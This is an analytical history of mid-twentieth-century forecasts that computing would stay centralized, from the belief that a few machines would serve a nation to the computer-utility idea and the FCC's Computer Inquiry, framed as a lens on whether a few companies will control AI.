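# Forecasts that computing would stay centralized, why they failed, and what they imply for AI

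## What it means for computing to be centralized

Computing is centralized when a few machines do most of it, when the machines are in a few places, when a few people or firms own them, or when a few firms supply them. From the 1940s to the 1970s, many computer experts expected it to stay centralized. Some thought a handful of machines would serve a whole country. Others expected firms to sell computing over wires, as power companies sell electricity, or expected the makers of large machines to keep the market. Personal computers proved most of these forecasts wrong, though cloud computing, in which customers rent computing from data centers over the internet, later revived part of the forecast that firms would sell computing over wires. Forecasters now make similar predictions about artificial intelligence, chiefly that a few companies will build and control the most capable systems. This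 report covers why informed people were so confident the last time and whether the AI forecasts repeat their mistake.

*Centralized vs. decentralized computing* (King, 1984) reviews nearly twenty years of debate among researchers and managers. King found that until the late 1970s, almost all the writers agreed that centralizing saves money, whatever else it does. Their best argument was Grosch's law, the 1953 rule that a computer's performance rises with the square of its price. By this rule, one big machine was a better buy than several small ones, and King cites later tests that supported the rule. Advocates of decentralization mostly didn't dispute the cost argument, but argued that users would get better service from machines they controlled.

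### The four respects

King splits the word "centralized" three ways: who makes the decisions, where the equipment stands, and which unit of the organization does the job. That suits a manager arranging the affairs of one company. A forecast about a country or an industry also has to cover how many machines exist and who makes them, so a slightly different split works better here:

- Number of machines: how many computers do the work.
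- Location: where they stand, whether in one room, in a few data centers, or on desks and in pockets.
- Ownership: who holds the machines and so decides who may use them, and for what. This takes in most of what King means by control. When a customer rents a machine, the maker keeps the legal title and the customer gets the day-to-day control, and the control usually matters more.
- Supply: how many firms make the machines, or the software that runs on them.

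Each of these also requires a unit, such as a university or a country. One computer per university is completely centralized within each university but fairly dispersed across the country. In March 1966, the trade magazine Computers and Automation, which had published the *Digital Computer Census* (1962), counted 32,504 American-made general-purpose computers in use at home and abroad. The IBM entries add up to about 18,400 machines, or 57 percent. American computing in 1966 was centralized in supply, but not in the number or location of machines.

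### The machines and how people used them

A mainframe is a large, expensive computer that serves a whole organization. The earliest commercial ones, in the 1950s, cost $1 million or more, according to the computer engineer Bell (2007) in *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes*. At that price, organizations wanted to keep their machines busy, and they usually did so with batch processing. Users handed in their jobs, often as decks of punched cards. An operator ran the jobs one after another, and the users got their results hours or days later. Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues (1974), in *Computer Manpower Outlook*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics study, use "batch processing" more narrowly, to mean one program working through a pile of similar records, as in a payroll run.

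Time-sharing lets many people use one computer at once, each as if alone on it. Each user sits at a terminal, a keyboard with a printer or screen, connected by a line to a computer elsewhere. People type so slowly that the computer can serve everyone else between one person's keystrokes. History of Computer Communications' *The Remarkable Growth in the Use of Computers* dates the first demonstration, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to November 1961. Time-sharing removed most of the waiting, but computing stayed centralized. Even when the terminals were miles apart, the computing happened on one machine in one room, under one owner.

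Minicomputers were smaller, cheaper computers of the 1960s and 1970s that a single department could own. Bell counts the PDP-8, which the Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1965 at $18,000, as the first. IBM's 7094, a big scientific mainframe, rented for $72,500 a month in the 1966 listings of Computers and Automation, so a department could buy a PDP-8 for about a week's rent on a 7094, though the PDP-8 was far less powerful. The lower price also changed who had to approve a purchase. King describes departments assembling minicomputer systems piece by piece, with each purchase small enough for a fairly junior manager to approve.

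The microprocessor, a computer's central processor on one mass-produced chip, arrived in 1971 and pushed prices down again. By 1980, according to King's figures, a complete small system with a disk drive, a terminal and a printer cost under $6,000. Some departments bought their own without telling top management or the central computing staff.

### Three cases

At a university whose only computer in 1965 was an IBM 7094, computing was centralized in every respect. There was one machine in one building, the computing center decided whose jobs ran first, and IBM had made the machine (and still owned it if the university rented). Beyond the campus, computing was centralized only through IBM's role as manufacturer and, for rented machines, owner. In March 1966, Computers and Automation listed 130 machines of this model and 115 of an improved version, alongside thousands of smaller computers,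 and each site had its own people deciding whose work came first.

An office in 1995 might have had fifty personal computers, made by several competing companies and all running Microsoft's Windows. By the standards of 1965, this was thoroughly decentralized computing, because the machines sat on the desks of the people who used them. But one firm supplied the operating system on every desk, set the terms on which other companies' programs ran, and collected a fee for nearly every machine. A forecaster who says "a few firms will dominate" therefore has to name the layer of supply, such as hardware or operating systems. IBM's rivals in the 1960s competed to sell whole computers, whereas in 1995 the strong position was in software that ran on any compatible machine.

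The third case is a phone in 2026 whose owner keeps photos in a cloud service. Judged by the number and location of computers, this is the most dispersed of the three cases. Shape of Code's *Computers installed in the UK during the 1960s* (2026) estimates that all the computers in Britain in 1969 might have had less combined computing capacity than one such phone. The owner owns the phone outright, but the photos sit in data centers that belong to one company, which can change the price or close the account. Bell expected something like this in 2007, when he wrote that small devices could take over much of personal computing by drawing on large central stores that would hold people's "personal information, photos, music, and video".

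### The terms for AI

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the program that uses them. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, usually in one data center or a few. Inference is easier to spread out, because separate copies of a model can answer requests on different machines, and a small enough model can run on a phone. One can therefore consistently forecast that few companies will train the best models and that inference will happen nearly everywhere.

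A frontier AI developer is a company whose models are among the most capable at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are current examples. Because the definition is relative, the list will be short in almost any future, including one in which dozens of other companies are only a month behind. Predicting that there will be only a few frontier developers is therefore a weak claim unless the forecaster also says how far behind everyone else will be.

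An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Its developer remains the supplier but gives up most of its control over where the model runs and who owns the hardware, so supply can stay with one firm while location and ownership spread to anyone with a suitable computer. The 1960s had no close equivalent, because nobody could copy a mainframe.

### How many computers there were

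Most accounts start in 1946 with ENIAC, the electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL). BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961) reports that it was running at the army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in January 1947. By 1955 IBM had installed 31 of its million-dollar 700-series machines and 80 of the smaller 650, with about 850 more on order, according to Ciardiello (2009), in *1955 computer survey in US*. History of Computer Communications gives 2,500 computers in use in 1959 and 50,000 in 1969. A 1969 trade digest, as reported by Shape of Code, implies that Britain had only about 1,800. Critchlow and colleagues, drawing on a 1972 industry report, put the total at more than 100,000. At the end of 1977 the United States alone had over 325,000, of which 66 percent were minicomputers, according to Gray (1979), in *Computers in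 the Federal Government*. Personal computers came onto the market in the late 1970s, and annual sales grew until 2012, when they reached 352.7 million, according to *Diffusion of Personal Computing Devices, 1977-2025*. Sales in 2025 were still more than 270 million. If a personal computer lasts four years or more, over a billion are in use in 2026, not counting phones.

The early figures are reliable only to the nearest order of magnitude. A count of over 14,000 that Computers and Automation reprinted for the end of 1961 included 7,141 card calculators and similar devices. The magazine's own total a year later was lower, at 12,882, mainly because it left out most of the calculators. Critchlow and colleagues also print a table that shows only 33,985 computers in use in the United States in 1970, well below the 50,000 that others gave for 1969. Disagreements of this size matter little when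 judging a forecast of a handful of machines, but they could easily determine whether a forecast about market shares was right.

The number of computers can also grow much faster than their total value. By Gray's estimates, the number of computers in the United States grew by over 24 percent a year in the 1970s while their total value grew by only about 11 percent, as one would expect if most of the new machines were small. Meanwhile, the fastest-growing class of general-purpose computer was the largest and most expensive. Minicomputers spread for years before anything replaced the mainframes, so someone who looked only at mainframe spending in 1977 could have concluded that centralized computing was thriving.

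### How to judge a forecast

To decide whether a forecast came true, we have to establish exactly what the forecaster predicted, by what date and on what condition, and then check in which of the four respects the prediction held or failed.

The meaning of some 1960s forecasts about time-sharing depends heavily on their wording. General Electric, the first computer company to back time-sharing, projected that 75 percent of all computers would support it by 1970. The forecast is reasonably specific, with a number and a date, but it concerns what machines would be able to do. The share of work that people actually did at terminals could have been far smaller. Because time-sharing puts many users on one computer, the forecast bears on the number of machines and their location, but not on who owns them. A bank with its own time-shared mainframe would count toward the 75 percent just as much as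 a firm selling computing to the public. Only an inventory of machines and their software in 1970 could therefore test the forecast, whether or not such firms succeeded.

IBM expected time-sharing to make up 30 percent of the computer market. *History of Computer Communications* reports this forecast without a date and doesn't specify whether the 30 percent refers to machines or revenue, so it is hard to see what would have refuted it. *Business Week* made a more specific forecast, which could be checked against ordinary sales figures. It projected that the time-sharing market would grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion within five years, or about 160 percent a year.

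Dates matter because an undated forecast can always be defended as not having come true yet. It deserves credit at most for getting the direction right. If a forecast gave a date and the predicted change came thirty years later, the forecast failed, even if its reasoning was sound, because anyone who invested based on it lost money.

A forecast's conditions are harder to identify, because forecasters often leave them unstated. Many who expected centralized computing assumed that large machines would keep computing more cheaply than small ones. A forecaster who wrote "as long as large machines stay cheaper" made no claim about what would happen if they didn't. One who left that condition out made a mistaken assumption, though it may have looked well supported at the time. The forecast "A few companies will control AI" has no date, doesn't specify whether the companies will train the models,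 run them or own the data centers, and depends on the unstated assumption that the best models will keep costing more than nearly anyone else can pay.

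## The view that a handful of machines would serve a whole country

The first forecasts that computing would stay centralized were about the number of machines. In the decade after the Second World War, several leading computer experts thought a country would need very few computers, perhaps only one and at most about ten. The arithmetic behind these forecasts was mostly sound, but the forecasts were very wrong. People remember them for that reason, which makes them a poor sample of how well experts forecast.

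### What each person said

The best-documented holder of this view is Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the director of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British government laboratory at Teddington, near London. In April 1946 he wrote a memo asking the government's research department to back the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer that Alan Turing had designed at the laboratory. *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, by Copeland and Proudfoot, quotes the memo at length. Because the machine would be so fast and could switch so easily between types of problem, Darwin thought it "very possible that the one machine would suffice to solve all the problems" that the whole country might bring to it. The machine would be at Teddington and belong to the state. Darwin hedged this forecast and gave no date. John Womersley, who ran the laboratory's mathematics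 division, had been blunter a month earlier. He told the laboratory's executive committee that a second ACE would cost roughly a quarter as much as the first, but that nobody would need one.

Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist who sat on that committee, supposedly said around 1950 that three computers would be enough for Britain. Two versions of the remark survive. B. V. Bowden, who wrote about the early British machines, recalled in 1970 that Hartree had told him that three computers then under construction, at Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need, and that nobody else would want a computer "or would be able to afford to buy" one. *Douglas Hartree*, a short profile on a website about the LEO computer, gives the other version, dated 1950, but names no witness. In it, Hartree lists the same three places, says their computers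 already exist, and supposes that Scotland ought to have one too. That makes four, and according to the computer-history journal *Resurrection*, people mainly remember Hartree for that number.

The conversation in Bowden's version is usually dated to around 1951, but by then the Cambridge machine had already been offering a regular service for a year. Hartree may have said similar things more than once. He probably thought Britain needed only a few computers, but neither version is good evidence for an exact number.

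Howard Aiken, who designed a large wartime calculator at Harvard, is credited with estimates ranging from two or three computers to a dozen for the world. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documentary evidence that Aiken once said one or two would suffice. But Aiken was talking about only one special kind of use, so Cohen considers the remark less mistaken than it looks. In 1952 Aiken said that people had "originally" thought half a dozen large computers would meet the country's needs.

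The best-known statement of this view is probably an invention. Thomas Watson Sr., who ran IBM from 1914 to 1956, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. His biographer Kevin Maney looked for the line in Watson's speeches and papers and in articles of the time, and didn't find it. In one of the earliest attributions, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported in May 1965 that Watson had estimated in the early 1950s that the American economy would need at most five of the new machines. In 1985 a San Diego newspaper columnist quoted the remark with the date 1958, and a year later someone posted it on the internet with the date 1943. It has circulated ever since, and in 2006 it came back as a serious forecast about cloud computing.

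IBM tells people who ask that Watson never said it. The company points to what his son, Thomas Watson Jr., then IBM's president, told stockholders in April 1953. The younger Watson said IBM had shown about 20 organizations the plans for the IBM 701, its first production computer for scientific work. The company expected five orders and "came home with orders for 18". (His autobiography gives slightly different figures, 11 firm customers and 10 likely ones.) The five in the quotation may come from this story, with the 18 orders left out, but nobody has shown the connection.

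Even leaving Watson aside, the view seems to have been common. *The Entrance of IBM*, from History of Computer Communications, cites a 1963 *Business Week* article, according to which most people in 1950 expected eight or ten giant "electronic brains" to satisfy everyone. The article was also written in hindsight, so Darwin's memo and the minutes of Womersley's meeting remain the best evidence of what people thought at the time.

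### Why so few seemed enough

Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person whose job was to do calculations by rote, often with a desk calculator. Many thousands of them worked in business, government and research. A planner in 1946 could therefore estimate the demand for computing by counting these people, then work out how many of them one machine would replace.

The calculation is easy to redo for a machine that actually ran. EDSAC, which Maurice Wilkes's group at Cambridge completed in May 1949, took 1.4 milliseconds to do an addition, according to Lavington's *Early British Computers* (1980). We can assume that a clerk with a desk calculator needed ten seconds, including the time to key in the numbers and write down the answer. If anything, this overstates the clerk's speed. *The Manchester Universal Electronic Computer*, a Ferranti sales brochure from the early 1950s, estimated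 that an operator could do about 500 ten-digit multiplications in a working day, or roughly one a minute. *The Engineer*, a trade magazine, put the figure at 600 in 1951, as it recalled in *The world's first general purpose computer*. Addition is faster than multiplication, but probably not much more than six times faster, because the clerk still has to copy out all the digits.

10 seconds ÷ 0.0014 seconds ≈ 7,100

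While EDSAC was doing useful work, it did as much as about 7,100 clerks. But early computers did useful work only part of the time. In 1952, NPL analyzed eight weeks of work on its first machine, the Pilot ACE. The computer had been on for about 46 hours a week, close to a clerk's working week, and paid work had filled 28 percent of those hours. Training, program testing and maintenance took up the rest. At that rate, EDSAC would have replaced about 2,000 clerks, and three such machines about 6,000. Many of a program's instructions also go to moving numbers around and keeping count, which lowers the figure, but running the machines at night could have made up for most of that.

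Suppose British laboratories, ministries and engineering firms employed 5,000 people full-time on scientific arithmetic. The number is a guess, but if it is about right and doesn't grow, three machines would be enough, with some capacity to spare. Darwin's case for a single machine was even stronger in theory, because Womersley expected the ACE to multiply two ten-figure numbers in 500 microseconds, about 20,000 times as fast as a normal calculating machine.

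Cost and the shortage of skilled staff were also good reasons to put the experts and the equipment in one place, even before anyone had formulated Grosch's law. In May 1946 the research department's advisers were prepared to recommend spending up to perhaps £100,000 on the ACE, when Turing's salary was £800 a year. Britain was poor enough to keep some food on ration until 1954. Very few engineers could build a computer or keep one running, and both Darwin and Womersley expected the machine to need a larger share of senior scientific staff than ordinary computing did.

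The machines were also much less dependable than their designers had hoped. The Pilot ACE ran its first program in May 1950 but didn't run for half an hour without an error until September. In October 1951 Sir Edward Bullard, Darwin's successor, complained that most electronic computers, including the laboratory's own, "do not really work regularly and reliably". An official deciding that month whether a typical British company should buy a computer could reasonably have said no.

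For a few years the estimates looked right. In a history of the IBM 701, Jones (1994) counted only about twenty projects in the world to build electronic stored-program computers as of January 1951. Bell has pointed out that if Watson had really said in 1943 that the world would buy five computers, he would have been right for about ten years.

### The plan for one British computer

The plan that accompanied Darwin's estimate failed before anyone could test the estimate. NPL had mathematicians but no engineers who could build the ACE. Turing wanted Tommy Flowers of the Post Office's research station, who had built the Colossus codebreaking machines during the war. The Post Office agreed early in 1946, but it had a large backlog of urgent work on the telephone system, and Flowers could spare only two engineers. They had trouble finding out what to build because Turing kept changing the design.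 One of them, Allen Coombs, remembered arriving at the laboratory to find that the previous week's idea was out of date.

That autumn Darwin turned to F. C. Williams, a radar engineer at a government research establishment in Malvern who was inventing a new type of computer memory. Darwin called the ACE his highest priority. But Williams was about to move to Manchester University, and he declined the contract the laboratory sent him. Lavington gives three reasons: Williams didn't need the money, the terms were more restrictive than academics were used to, and neither Turing's design nor Turing himself suited his way of working. Talks with Wilkes at Cambridge broke down by April 1947 for much the same reasons. By then Wilkes's group was already building EDSAC.

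So the two university groups that might have built the national computer each built their own instead. The laboratory also made little progress by itself. Harry Huskey, a visiting American engineer, began a small test machine there in 1947, but Darwin stopped the work after the head of a rival electronics group objected. Turing left for Cambridge that autumn and resigned the following May. Lavington writes that any chance of a national computer project had "evaporated by 1947".

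This alone doesn't show that Darwin was wrong about how many computers Britain needed. Lavington thinks that with different personalities and resources, the Post Office or the laboratory could have finished the machine by 1948, and Britain might then have managed with one for a while. The episode is better evidence about ownership, because everyone who could build a computer wanted to control one, and so did at least one customer. In March 1946, while the committee was still discussing the first ACE, the Ministry of Supply was already raising the possibility of a similar machine of its own for weapons research.

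The laboratory also changed its mind about duplicating the ACE. In 1951 it wanted to keep working with English Electric, an engineering company, partly so that the company could reproduce the machine "for any subsequent home or foreign demand". English Electric turned the Pilot ACE into a commercial product, the DEUCE, and delivered the first one to the laboratory in 1955. By then the Pilot ACE had earned about £100,000 in fees, including £24,000 for more than 80 jobs in 1954.

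### The demand that nobody had counted

All these estimates depended on the mostly unstated assumption that people would want about as much calculation as before once it became thousands of times faster. But the increase in speed also made calculation cheaper. If a machine with EDSAC's effective output of 2,000 clerks cost £100,000 and lasted five years, it would cost £20,000 a year, or £10 for as much arithmetic as one clerk does in a year. Staff and electricity might double or triple that, but the total would still be a small fraction of a clerk's salary. When the price of something falls that far, people usually buy a lot more of it.

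The people at the March 1946 meeting had most of the information they needed to see this. Hartree told them that the ACE would open up "completely new ranges of problems". Womersley had written to Darwin that whole fields of mathematics were closed to them because the computations were too long. Another member, Richard Southwell, worried that high charges would discourage universities from using the machine, which makes sense only if demand depends on price. Womersley's estimate that a copy would cost a quarter as much as the original should also have warned them that further machines would be much easier to afford. Yet the only demand they tried to measure was existing work. Perhaps the ACE looked so fast on paper that they expected it to handle any new work too.

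Faster machines created demand for new work, such as solving large sets of equations. The standard method involves inverting a matrix, a square table of numbers. Ferranti gave the time for a table with n rows as 0.04 × n³ seconds on its machine, or a little under six hours for 80 rows. By hand, it takes around n³ multiplications, here 512,000. A clerk doing 500 a day would need 1,024 working days, or about four years, before counting additions. Few people would have ordered such a calculation in 1946, so a survey of existing work would have shown almost none of this demand. Ferranti expected economists, among others, to want even larger calculations. Its customers had already used the machine to study how double stars form and how a growth hormone spreads through living tissue.

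Office work was a bigger omission. J. Lyons & Co., a British catering company, had a huge amount of accounting and started looking into computers early in 1947. The company gave £2,500 toward EDSAC, and from 1949 its engineers supervised construction of a modified version, the Lyons Electronic Office, or LEO. Lavington describes its aim, "automating office procedures", as novel. LEO was doing regular clerical jobs by November 1951 and a full range of business data processing by the end of 1953. It also took on outside scientific work, including jobs for the Ministry of Supply. Lyons set up a separate computer company in 1954.

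Darwin's examples had all been scientific: shell trajectories, land surveys and electric fields. An office needs much less arithmetic per record, but it has far more records and has to process them again every week or month. It also has deadlines. A catering company that must pay its staff on Friday can't easily wait for the national computer to finish the Air Force's bombing tables, even if the machine has plenty of spare capacity on average. Hartree helped create this new demand. He invited the Lyons representatives to Cambridge to meet him and Wilkes in 1947, and LEO Computers later named its headquarters Hartree House. If Bowden's account is right, Hartree was still saying years afterwards that nobody else would need a computer.

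The elder Watson overlooked the same market. His son wrote that his father had at first expected computers to have no effect on IBM's business, because he thought that they and punched-card machines "belonged in totally separate realms". Insurance companies disagreed, and in 1947 Prudential signed a contract for a UNIVAC, a rival's computer, years before the first one was ready.

When IBM started selling computers, it found out by accident how much customers would pay. Two of its staff, James Birkenstock and Cuthbert Hurd, thought they could find customers for 30 of what became the 701. IBM originally set the rental at $8,000 a month, but production cost much more than planned, and it had to raise the rental to as much as $17,600. Customers kept to their contracts anyway. The younger Watson wrote that "we could double the price and still not drive people away", and concluded that IBM had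 found "a new and powerful source of demand".

The price rise is better evidence than the orders, because it shows that the first customers were willing to pay at least twice what IBM originally asked. But those customers were unusual. IBM designed the 701 during the Korean War and at first called it the Defense Calculator. Many of the machines went to aircraft companies, the Navy and nuclear weapons laboratories, and the government probably paid a good part of the bill. So we can't infer much from the episode about what an ordinary company would have paid in 1952. It also doesn't show that the optimists inside IBM were right about the 701, since the company built only 19. Its successor, the 704, was almost three times as fast, and IBM sold 123.

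Some organizations wanted a computer even when it was hardly faster than a person. *Faster than Thought* (Bowden, 1953) has a chapter on the computer at Harwell, Britain's atomic research center. Its designers cared more about simplicity and reliability than about speed, and it did arithmetic little faster than a desk calculator. They meant it to take over routine work from "a few operators with desk machines". Any of the larger machines could have done this work in a few minutes a day, so Britain did not need the Harwell computer for its capacity. But Harwell had a steady supply of repetitive calculations and wanted a machine on site to do them.

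Hartree's number had proved too low by the end of 1953, when Britain had at least six computers: EDSAC, the Pilot ACE, the Ferranti machine at Manchester, LEO, the Harwell computer and another at the radar establishment in Malvern. By 1969 it had about 1,800. Most of these were probably much faster than EDSAC, but even if each had done only the work of 2,000 clerks, as EDSAC did, together they could have done the work of 3.6 million people. No government or company would have hired that many people to do arithmetic, so nobody could have predicted that much computing from a count of clerks in 1946.

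## The view that computing would be sold like electricity

By 1964 the United States probably had more than 20,000 computers, and hardly anyone could still believe that a country needed only three. Many experts now expected almost unlimited demand, with engineers, shopkeepers, schoolchildren and housewives all using computers. But they mostly expected these people to buy computing over wires from computer utilities, which would be companies or public bodies, rather than own a computer. The forecast was mainly about where computers would be and who would own them. There might be hundreds of machines, but they would stand in central plants and belong to the utility's operator, and customers would have only terminals.

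### A utility for one university

The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the idea in a 1961 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Fano (1964), in *The MAC System*, wrote that the lecture ended by describing a community utility that would supply computer power to each customer "where, when, and in the amount needed". McCarthy had started from a narrower problem, how long programmers took to get their programs working. In a 1959 memo, which he later posted online (McCarthy, 1996), he guessed that they would do this five times as fast with better facilities, including the chance to test a program as soon as they had written it. He argued that only time-sharing could make such facilities affordable.

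MIT then built a small version. Robert Fano, an MIT professor, led Project MAC, a research program the Defense Department funded. From November 1963 it ran what he called an experimental computer utility on an IBM 7094. In 1964 it had 108 ordinary terminals connected through the university's telephone exchange, though only 24 could be active at once. By 1967 there were about 180, some in people's homes, and each of MIT's two 7094s could serve about 30 people at a time.

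Its successor, Multics, was a more serious attempt at a utility. In *Toward the Computer Utility*, Dennis recalled that he and three colleagues spent much of the 1963–64 academic year visiting American manufacturers to find one that could build the hardware. IBM pressed them to take its new System/360, but they explained to its top managers that the design couldn't switch quickly enough between many users. General Electric agreed to modify one of its machines instead.

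### The case for sharing

Fano compared the computers of 1964 to early steam engines, which were far stronger than any person or animal but of little use to an individual worker until power lines could deliver their energy in small amounts. The case for delivering computing the same way had five premises, some sounder than others.

One reason was that large machines compute more cheaply. Under Grosch's law, a hundred departments that each spent $20,000 on a computer would get a hundred units of computing in total, but if they pooled the $2 million to buy one machine, they would get 10,000. Even if the law was true, which a later section examines, the savings stopped at the largest machine on the market. A second machine of that size cost as much as the first, so a company with fifty of them got no more computing per dollar than a company with one.

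The advocates also thought that each person needs very little computing but needs it immediately. Fano published a record of one of his own sessions that supports this. On June 9, 1964, he spent 63 minutes at a terminal writing, correcting and running a program to list prime numbers. The computer spent 1.3 minutes on his work, so it would have been idle about 98 percent of the time if he had had it to himself.

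Sharing should also even out the peaks in demand, so that a large utility wastes much less capacity than a small one. Suppose each user needs a processor 2 percent of the time, at moments unrelated to anyone else's. Thirty users then need 0.6 of a processor on average, but the utility has to own three, or five times the average, to be almost sure that nobody waits. Three thousand users need 60 processors on average, and about 83 are enough for the same assurance, only 38 percent above the average. But this works only if people's needs are independent, and office workers tend to want the computer at the same hours.

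Fano thought pooling programs and data mattered much more than cheap calculation. In *The Computer Utility and the Community*, Fano (1967) reported that users, not the system's programmers, had originally written more than half of its roughly 100 public commands. An editorial board reviewed new commands, as a journal reviews papers. The average user had 34 private files and links to 27 files belonging to other people. He found this surprising, because programmers at ordinary computing centers seldom used each other's work. His evidence comes from one university, where people were used to sharing their work and didn't have to make a profit from it. It also shows only that people benefit from sharing files, which they can do without sharing a processor if their own computers can exchange them.

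The last premise was that telephone lines already reached everyone, so the utilities wouldn't have to build a network. This was true, but the lines were expensive. Fano put terminals and communications at about 20 percent of Project MAC's operating cost, and expected them eventually to cost more than the computing in most cases. Paul Baran, an engineer at the research organization RAND, argued in *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967) that computing was getting cheaper so quickly that communications were already the main limit on cost. His *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (1968) reported that communications made up more than half the cost of some planned utilities.

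Time-sharing divided the cost of the processor among many users, but each user still had to pay for a telephone line. In Fano's session, the line would have been open for all 63 minutes and carried nothing for most of that time. Several users could have shared one line, but regulations made this illegal unless they all belonged to the same company. Baran objected that the rule gave large companies an unfair advantage. The rule also means some of the apparent economies of scale in computing came from the law rather than the machines.

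### Greenberger's comparison with electricity

The forecast reached the general public in May 1964, when Martin Greenberger, who taught management at MIT, published *The Computers of Tomorrow* in *The Atlantic* (Greenberger, 1964). He asked why computing hadn't already spread through industry as electricity had, and began by comparing their prices. Three cents could keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about 30,000 additions on a large computer, enough to balance a large number of monthly bank statements. Computing was also getting steadily cheaper, while electricity rates had been stable for over twenty years.

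Greenberger's figure for computing looks about right. The 7094 rented for $72,500 a month, which over 176 working hours comes to about 11 cents a second, so three cents bought a quarter of a second. But the figure leaves out overhead, telephone lines and programming, as he pointed out, and a customer would want much more than a quarter of a second. Fano's session took 78 seconds of computer time, which at the same rate is about $9, or the price of 300 nights of light. Project MAC's real costs were higher, because time-sharing equipment made the installation about 50 percent more expensive.

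Unlike electricity, computing also cost extra to sell in small amounts. A time-shared computer has to track everyone's work and keep moving programs in and out of its memory. Greenberger wrote that this could raise the cost to several times the simple estimate, though he expected the overhead to shrink once manufacturers designed computers for sharing. In Fano's record, the prime-number program ran for 8.4 seconds, and the system spent another 2.2 seconds moving it in and out of memory. By 1967 Fano thought Project MAC used its processor about as efficiently as a 7094 doing batch processing, so Greenberger was probably right that the overhead was temporary.

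Greenberger thought the analogy with electricity had three limits. Anyone can plug in a lamp, but computers were complicated, forbidding and usually far away. Electricity does its work through appliances built for single jobs, whereas a computer did almost everything itself and used the terminal mainly for input and output. And a power company sends every customer the same product, while a person using a computer directs it from moment to moment. He didn't think these limits would "kill the dream of large utilities". He noted that most electrical appliances had come well after the power lines, so special-purpose terminals might also come later.

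The need for dialogue also made peak demand harder to handle. Computing can't be stored, so a utility has to own enough machines for its busiest hour. If demand in that hour is three times the average, two-thirds of the capacity is idle on average, and customers have to pay for it. Project MAC eased the problem by letting people leave long jobs to run when the computer was less busy, but that doesn't help someone waiting at a terminal for an answer. Greenberger hoped that charging by the amount and type of use would relieve the crowding, since much of it came from people using the experimental systems for free.

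Greenberger counted the falling price of computing as an advantage for the utility, but it also made the utility easier to do without. Few households generate their own electricity, partly because small generators have never become cheap enough to be worth the trouble. If generators had become hundreds of times cheaper every decade, many more people would have bought one. Greenberger asked whether some large companies would run their own information utilities, as some had their own power plants, but he didn't consider that a family might do the same.

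### Who would run the utilities

According to Greenberger, electricity companies were regulated monopolies because their equipment was expensive and because several sets of power lines in one city would be wasteful. Computer utilities would use existing telephone lines, so only the first reason clearly applied to them. But he thought it would also be wasteful for several companies each to write the huge supervisory program that a utility would need, which might be useless on any machine but the one it was written for. This might "tip the balance in favor of a regulated monopoly". But he also thought competition would encourage the imagination and hard work that the project needed. If the industry stayed private, he expected "one or two firms of giant proportions" to dominate it.

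Greenberger made a good point about programming. A program costs the same to write whether ten people use it or ten million, so the company with the most customers can charge each of them the least. This is a reason to expect few software suppliers, but it doesn't imply that computers would have few owners. By 1995, most office computers ran one company's operating system but belonged to that company's customers.

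Fano was less sure that the industry would be a monopoly. In 1967 he pointed out that different companies could connect their systems so that customers saw a single network, much as people can deposit a check from one bank at another. He also divided the business into manufacturing, communication, operation and something like publishing, in which independent programmers would offer their work through a utility that collected royalties for them. He asked whether the public would be better off with competition in all four, and complained that people had given the question very little thought.

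The idea of selling computing like electricity got more attention in the mid-1960s. Douglas Parkhill wrote a book about it, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966), and the economist Manley Irwin discussed competition and regulation in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1967. Some companies already wanted to provide the service. Rough Type's *Cloud computing, circa 1965* quotes a plan in which Western Union, the telegraph company, offered to become the nation's information utility. Western Union thought the market was probably at least as large as that of any existing national utility. It also warned that the country would be alarmed if the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, took on this role and became even bigger.

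Ownership raised concerns about privacy as well as size. In *Some Thoughts About the Social Implications of Accessible Computing*, a 1965 conference paper, David and Fano expected a community's computer to record nearly every significant thing its members did. They doubted that the people in charge of it could resist pressure from government agencies and powerful individuals, and asked whether society could trust those in charge at all. One of their suggestions was to keep personal files decentralized and merge only impersonal information at the center.

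### The FCC's Computer Inquiry

In November 1966 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone and telegraph services, opened an inquiry into computers and communications. It had to decide whether selling computing over telephone lines should be a regulated business, and whether telephone companies should be allowed to do it. Several of them wanted to, since they owned computers large enough for their busiest hours and had a lot of idle computer time to sell.

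According to the appeals court ruling on the inquiry's result, *GTE Service Corporation and GTE Data Services Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (Second Circuit, 1973), sixty parties submitted about 3,000 pages of comments. The FCC didn't have the staff to analyze them, so it hired the Stanford Research Institute, which produced seven reports. The commissioners reached a final decision in March 1971 by a vote of four to three.

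The regulators decided not to regulate data processing. They found that the business was competitive and fairly easy to enter, because a new firm could lease a computer and hire programmers for a relatively small investment. In their view, a firm's success depended more on good programs and useful features than on the size of its computer. They reserved the right to reconsider if the industry's structure changed.

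The commissioners adopted a policy of "maximum separation" for telephone companies. A company with revenue above $1 million a year could sell data processing only through a separate firm with its own officers, staff, accounts and computers. Otherwise it might make telephone customers pay for its computing business, or give that business better terms than it gave competitors. Telephone companies also couldn't sell spare time on the computers that ran their networks, though the chance to do so was what had attracted some of them to data processing.

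The Bell System couldn't enter the data processing business. A 1956 antitrust settlement confined it, with a few exceptions, to regulated communications services, and the FCC had just decided not to regulate data processing. That decision shut out the company best placed to run a national computing utility.

The court upheld most of the rules in 1973. It struck down one that barred a telephone company from buying data processing from its own affiliate and another that barred the affiliate from using the parent company's name. Both were meant to protect competition in data processing, and the judges held that the FCC had no authority over a market it had declined to regulate.

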